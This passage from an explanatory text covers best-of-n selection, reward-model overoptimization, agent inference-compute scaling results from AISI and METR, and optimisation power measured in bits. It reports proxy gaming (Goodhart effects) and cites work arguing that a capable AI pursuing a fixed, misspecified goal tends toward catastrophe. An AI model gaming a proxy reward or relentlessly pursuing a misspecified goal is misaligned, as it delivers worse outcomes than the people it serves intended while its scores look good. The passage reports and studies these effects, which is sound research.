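In many tasks, a searcher who has neither a reliable test nor short answers to count can still score each candidate and pick the highest-scoring one. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer, using people's choices between pairs of answers.

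The highest-scoring option's score is usually too high, even if the scores are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives the example of three projects that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, and her errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of her three estimates is 0.85 on average, so if she picks that project she should expect to be disappointed by that amount. This happens because the highest estimate tends to be the one with the luckiest error. With 10 such projects the expected disappointment is 1.54, and with 100 it is 2.51.

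She loses nothing by her choice here, since the projects are equally good. The curse is weaker when the projects' true values differ. Smith and Winkler calculate in a 2007 correction that if the true values are one unit apart, she picks the best project 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. If they are three units apart, she picks the best one 98% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.07.

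So the curse makes her forecast too optimistic, but it doesn't follow that looking at more candidates leads to a worse choice. Suppose the quality of candidates also follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and is independent of the errors:

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Average quality if the scores were perfect |
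|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winner's score is luck in both rows, but its quality still doubles. In general, if V is the quality and X the error, and both are normal with a mean of zero, the expected quality of a candidate is its score multiplied by

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

This is a fixed fraction of the score, so in this model a higher score always means higher expected quality.

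### When the winner gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that real proxies can do worse than that. Having people judge huge numbers of answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices and used these as proxies. As n grew, the winner's proxy score kept rising, but its true quality rose at first and then fell.

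They measured the strength of selection by

D = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of winning answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. D is 0 for one candidate, about 3.6 for 100 and about 10 for 60,000. With d = √D, the gain in true quality was close to

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

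The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that d, or four times the D. If it peaks at 148 candidates, where D is 4, it reaches zero at about 24 million candidates, where D is 16. So if the formula holds that far, a searcher who goes somewhat past the peak loses little. Larger proxies and more training data both led to better true scores.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the fall in quality, because quality would then always rise with the score. Wrong scores alone aren't enough to cause it either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The fall must come from the distribution of the errors, or from a connection between errors and quality.

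To see why the distribution matters, imagine an essay contest where a clerk types in the marks and occasionally adds a few extra digits by mistake. With 20 entries, the highest mark probably belongs to a good essay, but with a million, it belongs to the essay with the largest typing error. Since the clerk makes these mistakes as often on bad essays as on good ones, the winner is about as good as an essay picked at random.

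*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for scores that are the sum of quality and an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality increases without limit.

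Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 answers from a language model, which suggests that its errors were light-tailed. But they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee that further search is safe.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what happens to best-of-n selection when quality has an upper limit:

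| Errors in the proxy | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (tails that shrink exponentially), independent of quality | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for poor candidates | Can end below the average |

The last row is the most troubling, because there a searcher with a large budget does worse than one who picks at random. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a similar case in which each answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, those of wrong answers have μ₂ and σ₂, and both are normally distributed. Among n answers of one kind, the highest score is roughly

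μ + σ√(2 log n).

If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best right answer usually wins when n is small and the best wrong answer when n is large. The best wrong answer catches up at about

n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)).

This number is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If the means are 1.5 apart, n* is about 90 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 66 million when they differ by 0.25. Two reward models that look almost the same in ordinary use can therefore have very different safe budgets.

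An imperfect proxy slows progress even when right answers eventually score highest. With a perfect verifier, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, n. Yano and colleagues show that when the proxy's scores are normally distributed, the chance of failure shrinks only about as fast as a power of n.

Evidence from real reward models is mixed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best with two answers to choose from and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, one by 17.1 points.

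Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out, which eventually makes accuracy decline as the number of candidates grows. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell at large n on two sets of mathematics problems and a test of general knowledge. These findings are compatible with those of Gui and colleagues, because a decline that begins at several hundred candidates can't show up among 32. With a few dozen candidates, the risk of a decline seems mostly limited to particular tasks and reward models, but that is weak evidence about what happens with thousands.

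A proxy's training data also limits how much a searcher can gain from it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a proxy built from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain over an average answer is at most

σ√(2 min{D, log(1 + 2rM)}),

where r is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to the question. Once D exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this limit. Since D grows roughly like log n, the number of candidates worth examining grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. In their experiments, they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best gain they could get grew about as slowly as the formula predicts.

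### Discounting for a flawed proxy

One reply is that a searcher who knows the limits of her proxy can allow for them. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis to do this. The analyst starts with a probability distribution for the true values of projects in general. She then moves each estimate towards the typical value, adjusting less reliable estimates more. In the example where quality and error vary equally, she would halve every score, which would make her forecasts right on average.

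But halving every score doesn't change their order, so she would still choose the same candidate. A more realistic forecast can help her decide whether to act at all, but to choose a better candidate she has to know which scores to trust less. Suppose candidate A scores 3 and candidate B scores 4, quality has a variance of 1, and the error variance is 1 for A and 4 for B. The expected quality is then 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for A and 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 for B, so she should choose A.

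If she knows all these distributions, the reply is correct. Further candidates and their scores are free information, which by Good's theorem can't lower the expected quality of her choice, as calculated from her own probabilities. But if she is wrong about how errors vary, her discounted score is another flawed proxy, and searching for the highest discounted score will favour candidates whose errors she has underestimated.

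This matters most for a capable agent that fixes its goal once and then pursues it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, misspecified goal tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or random behaviour would be safe. They also find that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. An agent that works out its discount once and never revises it would have a fixed goal.

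A searcher can also be cautious without knowing the exact distribution of errors. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) designed a selection rule that limits how strongly it favours high-scoring answers. They prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate as n grows, whereas ordinary best-of-n can eventually get worse.

Caution still can't supply information that the proxy lacks. Let ε be the proxy's typical error on ordinary answers (the square root of the mean squared error), and suppose we want to match the average quality of the best 1/C of the model's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there are cases where it falls short by at least

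(1/4) × ε√C.

Suppose answers get marks out of 100, the proxy is typically off by 5 marks, and we want to match the top 1% of answers. The shortfall can then be at least 12.5 marks. The rarer the answers we hope to find, the more accurate the proxy has to be.

Learning how a proxy goes wrong usually requires checking answers by another method. Gui and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong. They used half of the data to choose a maximum number of candidates for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test that choice. In the six combinations where high scores were a bad sign, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was only 0.85 points, because most needed no limit.

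Yano and colleagues tried to work without answers already marked right or wrong. Their program looks for two clusters in the scores, treats the higher one as containing the right answers, and stops when it estimates that more candidates would lower accuracy. This helped in cases where accuracy would otherwise have declined. But if wrong answers score higher on average, the program picks the wrong cluster, and it can't detect the mistake from the scores alone.

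Extreme scores are the hardest to check because they are rare. Suppose a proxy is reliable except for the top one in 10,000 scores, which all belong to worthless answers. With 100 candidates, there is a 1% chance that at least one of these answers is among them, so a test would probably find nothing wrong. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and whenever such an answer is present, one gets the highest score and is selected. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a rising curve will keep rising beyond the largest number of candidates tested.

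## What measurements on AI systems show

Most published results for AI systems give the share of tasks in a set that a model solves. When researchers vary the budget, they get a curve averaged over easy and hard tasks, which can look quite different from the curve for any single task.

### Many tasks at once

Suppose a model's chance p of solving a task on one try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of tasks, and a perfect verifier checks every answer. On each task, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. The share of the whole set still unsolved after k tries is the average of these chances:

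∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1).

After nine tries, 10% of the tasks remain unsolved. If every task had the average 50% chance of being solved on each try, only 0.2% would remain unsolved. Cutting the unsolved share from 10% to 1% takes 90 more tries in the mixed set, compared with three or four if every task had that same 50% chance.

Later tries add less because the tasks still unsolved are harder, as with the mixture of easy and hard safes earlier. After k failures on a task, the model's average chance of success on the next try is 1/(k + 2), which falls from one in two at the start to one in eleven after nine failures.

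Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when such an average follows a power law. Suppose that for very small p, the density of tasks is close to C × p^(b − 1), where b and C are positive constants. Then for large k the unsolved share is close to

C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is just a number that depends on b. (They state the theorem for the negative logarithm of the success rate, which almost equals the unsolved share when that share is small.) They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law, the set must contain very hard tasks in this proportion.

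When the chances of solving the tasks are evenly spread, b = 1, and halving the unsolved share takes about twice as many tries. When b = 0.5, the set contains far more tasks with almost no chance of being solved, and the same reduction takes four times as many tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems that language models from the Pythia family had attempted many times. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more tries, while the failure rate averaged over problems followed a power law. They then used the theorem to forecast the average curve by estimating how the single-try chances were distributed and calculating the curve from that, rather than extending the curve directly. On artificial data where the true exponent was known, this reduced the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold.

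Any such forecast depends on tasks the model has not yet solved. If the model has no chance on 5% of the tasks, the unsolved share levels off at 5%. After 10,000 failed tries, an impossible task looks the same as one with a one-in-a-million chance per try, so we can't tell from the data whether the power law continues.

### Spending one budget on many tasks

Mixed difficulty also affects how best to divide a budget of tries. Suppose the model has 1,000 tasks, with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 1,000 tries in total. If it tries each task once, it solves 500 on average. If it stays with each task until it succeeds, it solves about 150, because a few very hard tasks use up most of the tries.

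In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) call their version of the better policy reset-and-discard. The model tries every task once, drops the ones it has solved, and repeats with the rest. They prove that no other way of allocating independent tries does better on average when the difficulty of the tasks is unknown. Each failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next try is always most likely to succeed on a task with the fewest failures.

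A small Llama model solved 81% of grade-school mathematics problems after one round of reset-and-discard, but 34% when it used the same number of tries and stayed with each problem until it was solved. On a set of real software bugs, reset-and-discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same share.

These ratios somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since few engineers would let an agent work on one bug forever. A limit of a few tries per task would avoid the worst waste. The method also doesn't help a user with a single task, because the hazard rate on that task is constant and the user has no other task to switch to.

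The proof assumes that a model learns nothing from its failures. In preliminary experiments, reset-and-discard still beat a method that showed the model its previous wrong answer. Reset-and-discard keeps its advantage with an imperfect verifier, provided the rates of false passes and false rejections sum to less than one. But a task still leaves the pool if the verifier passes a wrong answer.

Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for the small Llama model on a set of 164 programming problems. With that exponent, halving the share of problems left unsolved takes nearly eight times as many tries.

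### Agents with larger token budgets

An agent with a larger token budget can repeat its attempts, but it can also run a program, read the error message and fix the fault. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much this helps in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026).

The tests used six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Each model worked on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, using the same simple agent software. Each run was limited to 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the working record grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part so the run could continue.

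The agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement. The researchers did five runs per task in each condition. A separate model ended a run when three submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer.

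The table compares the usual published budget for each benchmark with the largest budget in the study. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the upper end. Gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own scale. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
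|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

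TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its usual budget is close to the largest tested. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of the usual budgets.

The averages are rough. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread around the average gain was nearly as large as the gain, and the study included only 12 FrontierMath problems.

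On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. The results for Humanity's Last Exam, where agents had no tools, partly support this. Repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when agents learned whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they didn't. On TerminalBench, where an agent can see what its commands do, the same feedback made no significant difference.

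A user with a hard question rarely has anyone to confirm each guess, so the 9.3 points are closer to what she could expect. Even that figure is too high, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with several shorter parallel runs on the same total budget. The shorter runs did best on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam and worst on tasks in which the agent gradually changes files or programs, where a fresh run has to rebuild everything.

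Newer models benefited more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks, and on every benchmark except HealthBench they were more consistent on the tasks they could solve. They didn't always use fewer tokens, and AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Right answers that an agent gives up

All these curves show F and can't fall, because the researchers credited each run from the moment of its best submission, whatever the agent submitted later.

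When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that reached a right answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

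The HealthBench results suggest caution about longer runs, because extra tokens barely raised the best score an agent reached, and the agent often didn't finish with its best-scoring answer.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that extending a single run eventually stopped helping. With parallel runs, the agents produced right answers that they then failed to pick out.

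*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports more favourable results. It used Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players, to compare four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems kept improving over the whole range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked and then shrank.

The study compares the agents with independent sampling. If one searcher makes ten times as many independent tries as another, the odds are ten to one that she finds the better solution. Those odds equal a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, so independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget.

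The two studies needn't conflict. An Elo rating rises with even a small improvement in a solution, while a pass-or-fail score can stay flat until the solution is good enough to pass.

### Human hours and tokens

Tasks that take people longer also take AI agents more tokens. For each of 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it to the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

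AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are a rough guide at best, because they rise faster than the fitted power law predicts. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, but the token figure is roughly a thousand times as large. The comparison also leaves out tasks that no agent solved, which may include those that need the most tokens.

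With a fixed token budget, models fail at long tasks first. In one simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's set of shorter hacking puzzles, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more.

A larger token budget lengthens a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. On the shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

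In both cases, a budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long. The number of tokens a task needs grows no faster than the task's length, so if agents failed only because they ran out of tokens, the horizon should have become at least 20 times as long. Agents probably also fail on long tasks for reasons that a larger budget doesn't remove.

### Why a time horizon is not a budget curve

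A budget curve shows how an agent's performance on the same tasks changes as it gets more tokens. A time horizon instead compares different tasks by how long they take a human expert, with the agent working under whatever budget the evaluators chose. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than human experts.

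Toby Ord's half-life model, introduced earlier, makes the contrast clear. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is

2^(−T/H).

The chance of success falls exponentially with task length, halving with each extra H, because a longer task adds chances to fail. In blind search, a larger budget adds chances to succeed, so the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of tries.

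Suppose a task is ten half-lives long, meaning that it has ten stages and an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each one. A single run succeeds about once in 1,000 times, so an agent that starts over after each failure needs about 1,000 runs on average. If the agent can check and save its work after each stage, it needs an average of two tries per stage, or 20 in all, which is about as much work as two complete runs. This may partly explain why extra budget helps so much on tasks where agents can test their work as they go.

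Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but the METR study that introduced the measure found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. The model also implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the paper's estimate is 35%. For March, it estimates 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, compared with the 5% that squaring gives.

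Differences in task difficulty are a natural explanation for why the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential curve as tasks get longer. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If the risk of failure per hour varies that much between kinds of work, low-risk tasks make up most of the successes at long durations, which slows the fall in the average. The risk could still be constant within each task.

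The curve that METR fits falls more slowly too. With T and H as before, it has the form

1 / (1 + (T/H)^β).

With a β of about 0.86, the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, in line with METR's early data. A task ten times as long as the 50% horizon then has a 12% chance of success, compared with 0.1% under the half-life model. METR's data for individual tasks show why the average success rate is a poor guide to whether a retry would succeed. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

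METR normally makes six runs per task. Six tries would have solved about two-thirds of these tasks. If each run had been an independent coin toss, six tries would have solved 98% of them, and only about 3% would have had the same result in all six runs. More runs might solve some of the tasks that six tries would have left unsolved, but these data can't show how many.

### Longer horizons and harder measurement

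METR's original data showed its horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving quickly at work relevant to AI research, but that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The update added much longer tasks, as well as tasks whose success a program can't easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of how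 well a model does work that depends on judgement.

The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated an earlier METR analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28–47% after accounting for people who had tried the tasks and failed. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

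Tenfold increases in an AI system's time horizon aren't all equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The token budget can affect the growth trend more than uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. On AISI's hacking tasks, the trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget, so a small budget understates their ability more. Horizons from different years are therefore hard to compare without knowing how many tokens the agents could use.

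### Large budgets with little return

A flat budget curve may only mean that the agent stopped before using its budget. The web-search agent in the first section made about 14 searches per question even when it could make 100. McFadyen and colleagues note that turn limits, time limits and poor handling of long records can also produce a flat curve. To reduce this problem, they prompted the agent after each submission to improve its answer or try something substantially different.

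Agents can leave much of their token budget unused, because a run ends if the agent keeps submitting the same answer. To find out whether more search would help, researchers have to get the agent to look for new candidates, since an agent that is only required to use all its tokens could repeat old work.

In other cases, an agent stops improving despite having plenty of budget. On the simulated 20-hour cyberattack, two of the five models levelled off before they reached 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, lacked the ability to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off because it was already completing a large share of the steps.

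Longer reasoning can also make the final answer worse. Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to produce this effect. In one, a model had to count a couple of objects described alongside irrelevant numbers. In another, it had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives, only some of which were useful. Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant details as their reasoning grew longer. OpenAI's reasoning models were less affected by these distractions, but tended to apply a familiar solution when a question resembled a well-known problem.

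The researchers designed these tasks to cause trouble, so their results don't measure how often longer reasoning does harm in ordinary use. The AISI results are better evidence of that, and they suggest that the risk varies greatly with the task. Agents often abandoned their best answers on HealthBench but kept them on SWE-Bench Pro.

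## Optimisation power in bits and what it costs in search time

Two locksmiths may each open half of their safes, even though one works on two-digit codes and the other on six-digit codes. To compare them, we need to know how hard the safes were to open as well as how often each locksmith succeeded. *Optimisation power* measures how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have been if nobody had been trying for it.

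### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the measure in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a *preference ordering*, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a *baseline distribution*, which gives their probabilities if no optimisation took place. The optimisation power of an outcome x, in bits, is

OP(x) = −log₂ P₀(an outcome at least as good as x),

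where P₀ is the probability under the baseline distribution. Each extra bit means that an outcome this good was half as likely.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that compares several such measures, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the chance of doing at least this well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits. The worst would score zero, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

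For a safe with a six-digit code, the baseline might be a child who presses six keys at random. The child opens it one time in a million, so a locksmith who opens it scores log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits. If the baseline also includes an owner who leaves the safe unlocked one day in four, an open safe scores only 2 bits.

We can also score a plan by averaging the optimisation power of its possible outcomes. When the goal is just to open the safe, this average is the chance of success, S(t), multiplied by 19.9 bits, so it can fall over time. The hundred locksmiths who phoned in their codes averaged 12 bits at noon, when 60 of them had the right code, and 10 bits at three o'clock, when 50 did.

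### Bits as surprise

Yudkowsky interprets optimisation power as the surprise an observer should feel if she believes no optimiser is at work. Suppose a raffle has 1,024 tickets, and the organiser's cousin wins first prize with his only ticket. In a fair raffle this has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so it scores 10 bits. If he would certainly have won a rigged raffle, his win makes the odds of rigging 1,024 times higher, doubling them once for each bit. An observer who had put the odds at 1 to 10,000 should now put them at about 1 to 10.

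A high score isn't always evidence of an optimiser, as a comment on Yudkowsky's post points out. If the cousin comes fourth, he scores 8 bits, because a fair raffle places him fourth or better only once in 256 draws. But someone who rigged the raffle would have given him first prize, so fourth place suggests that nobody did. To weigh the evidence properly, we have to compare the chance of exactly fourth place with and without rigging, whereas optimisation power uses only the chance of fourth place or better in a fair raffle.

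The observer also has to know the preference ordering before she sees the result, or infer it from other evidence. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion, so if she could decide afterwards that somebody had wanted exactly that sequence, every sequence would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky's test is whether a description of what an agent wants and how powerful it is saves more bits in predicting later events than it takes to state.

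### What each doubling of tries buys

A blind searcher's tries are random draws from the baseline distribution, so we can convert bits into search time. If her target consists of all outcomes worth at least b bits, each try hits it with probability 2^(−b). By the earlier formula for blind search, her chance of hitting it within n tries is then about

1 − exp(−n/2^b).

For a target of 20 bits, 2^b is 1,048,576:

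| Tries | Chance of hitting a 20-bit target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 727,000 | 50% |
| 1.05 million | 63% |
| 4.83 million | 99% |

A few bits make a large difference to the chance of success. With 1.05 million tries, the searcher is almost certain to hit a 17-bit target, but has a 12% chance of hitting a 23-bit target and a 0.1% chance of hitting a 30-bit one.

We can also work out how many bits the best of n tries scores on average. Suppose there are so many possible outcomes that ties are negligible. A random draw then has a 1/2 chance of scoring more than one bit, a 1/4 chance of scoring more than two, and in general a 2^(−b) chance of scoring more than b. This is an exponential distribution, so a single draw with no optimisation scores 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, on average.

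To find the average for the best of n draws, think of each score as the lifetime of a light bulb with a constant hazard rate and a mean life of 1.44 hours. If we switch on n bulbs together, the first fails after 1.44/n hours on average. The other n − 1 are still as good as new, so the next fails after a further 1.44/(n − 1) hours, and so on. The last bulb to fail, which corresponds to the highest score, lasts on average

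H_n/ln 2, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For large n this is close to log₂ n + 0.83.

| Tries | Average score of the best, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

The second try adds 0.72 bits on average, and each later doubling of the number of tries adds close to one bit. The standard deviation of individual searches' scores levels off at about 1.85 bits as the number of tries grows.

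At a thousand tries a second, a target of 10 bits takes about a second on average, 20 bits take 17 minutes, 30 bits take 12 days and 40 bits take 35 years. A computer ten times as fast adds only 3.3 bits to what the searcher can reach in a given time.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyses best-of-n selection using Rényi's light-bulb decomposition, and shows that the formula Gao and colleagues used for the divergence D is an upper limit. D and optimisation power are easy to confuse because both grow by about one bit each time n doubles. But D is zero for a single draw, and for large n the formula, converted to bits, gives about 2.3 bits less than the average optimisation power.

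The one-bit rule fails when there are few possible outcomes. With eight equally likely outcomes, a single draw averages 1.09 bits instead of 1.44, and the score cannot exceed 3 bits, however many tries there are.

The rule also assumes that the searcher recognises her best find. In the earlier example where error made up half the variation in scores, the average quality of the top scorer among 1,000 candidates corresponds to only 6.5 bits, compared with 10.7 under perfect scoring. Each doubling of the number of candidates, from 10 to 1,000, added about 0.55 bits with the imperfect scores and one bit with perfect ones.

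### Targets that split into parts

Blind search is impractical for very narrow targets. In Yudkowsky's example, randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. A trillion tries provide only about 40 bits of optimisation power. A playwright can find the play in parts, judging each scene before she writes the next.

Suppose each switch on the safe with 20 switches has a small light that comes on when the switch is right. If the locksmith sets the first switch at random until its light comes on, she needs two tries on average. She then leaves it and moves to the next. All 20 switches take her about 40 tries, instead of about a million without the lights. Opening the safe counts as 20 bits of optimisation either way, but with the lights she does it about 26,000 times faster.

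W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and early theorist of self-regulating machines, made this calculation in *Design for a Brain* (1952) to help explain how a brain with billions of cells could adapt within a lifetime. Suppose each of a system's N parts has a chance p of coming right on any try. If all the parts must come right at the same moment, the average wait is 1/p^N tries. If they come right one after another, and each stays right, it is N/p. If the searcher works on all of them at once, and each stays right, Ashby estimates that the wait is of the order of 1/p rounds. For the 20 switches it is about 5.7 rounds, which is longer than 1/p because the searcher has to wait for the slowest switch.

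Ashby also imagines watching traffic for number plates that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. Ten consecutive cars with those endings would take about ten billion cars to appear. But if we wait for a 0, then for a 1, and ignore the cars in between, his formula gives 10/0.1, or 100 cars. (The book says about fifty.)

A target doesn't have to split into very small parts for the saving to be large. If 20 bits split into k equal parts, the search takes about k × 2^(20/k) tries:

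| Parts | Bits in each | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 |

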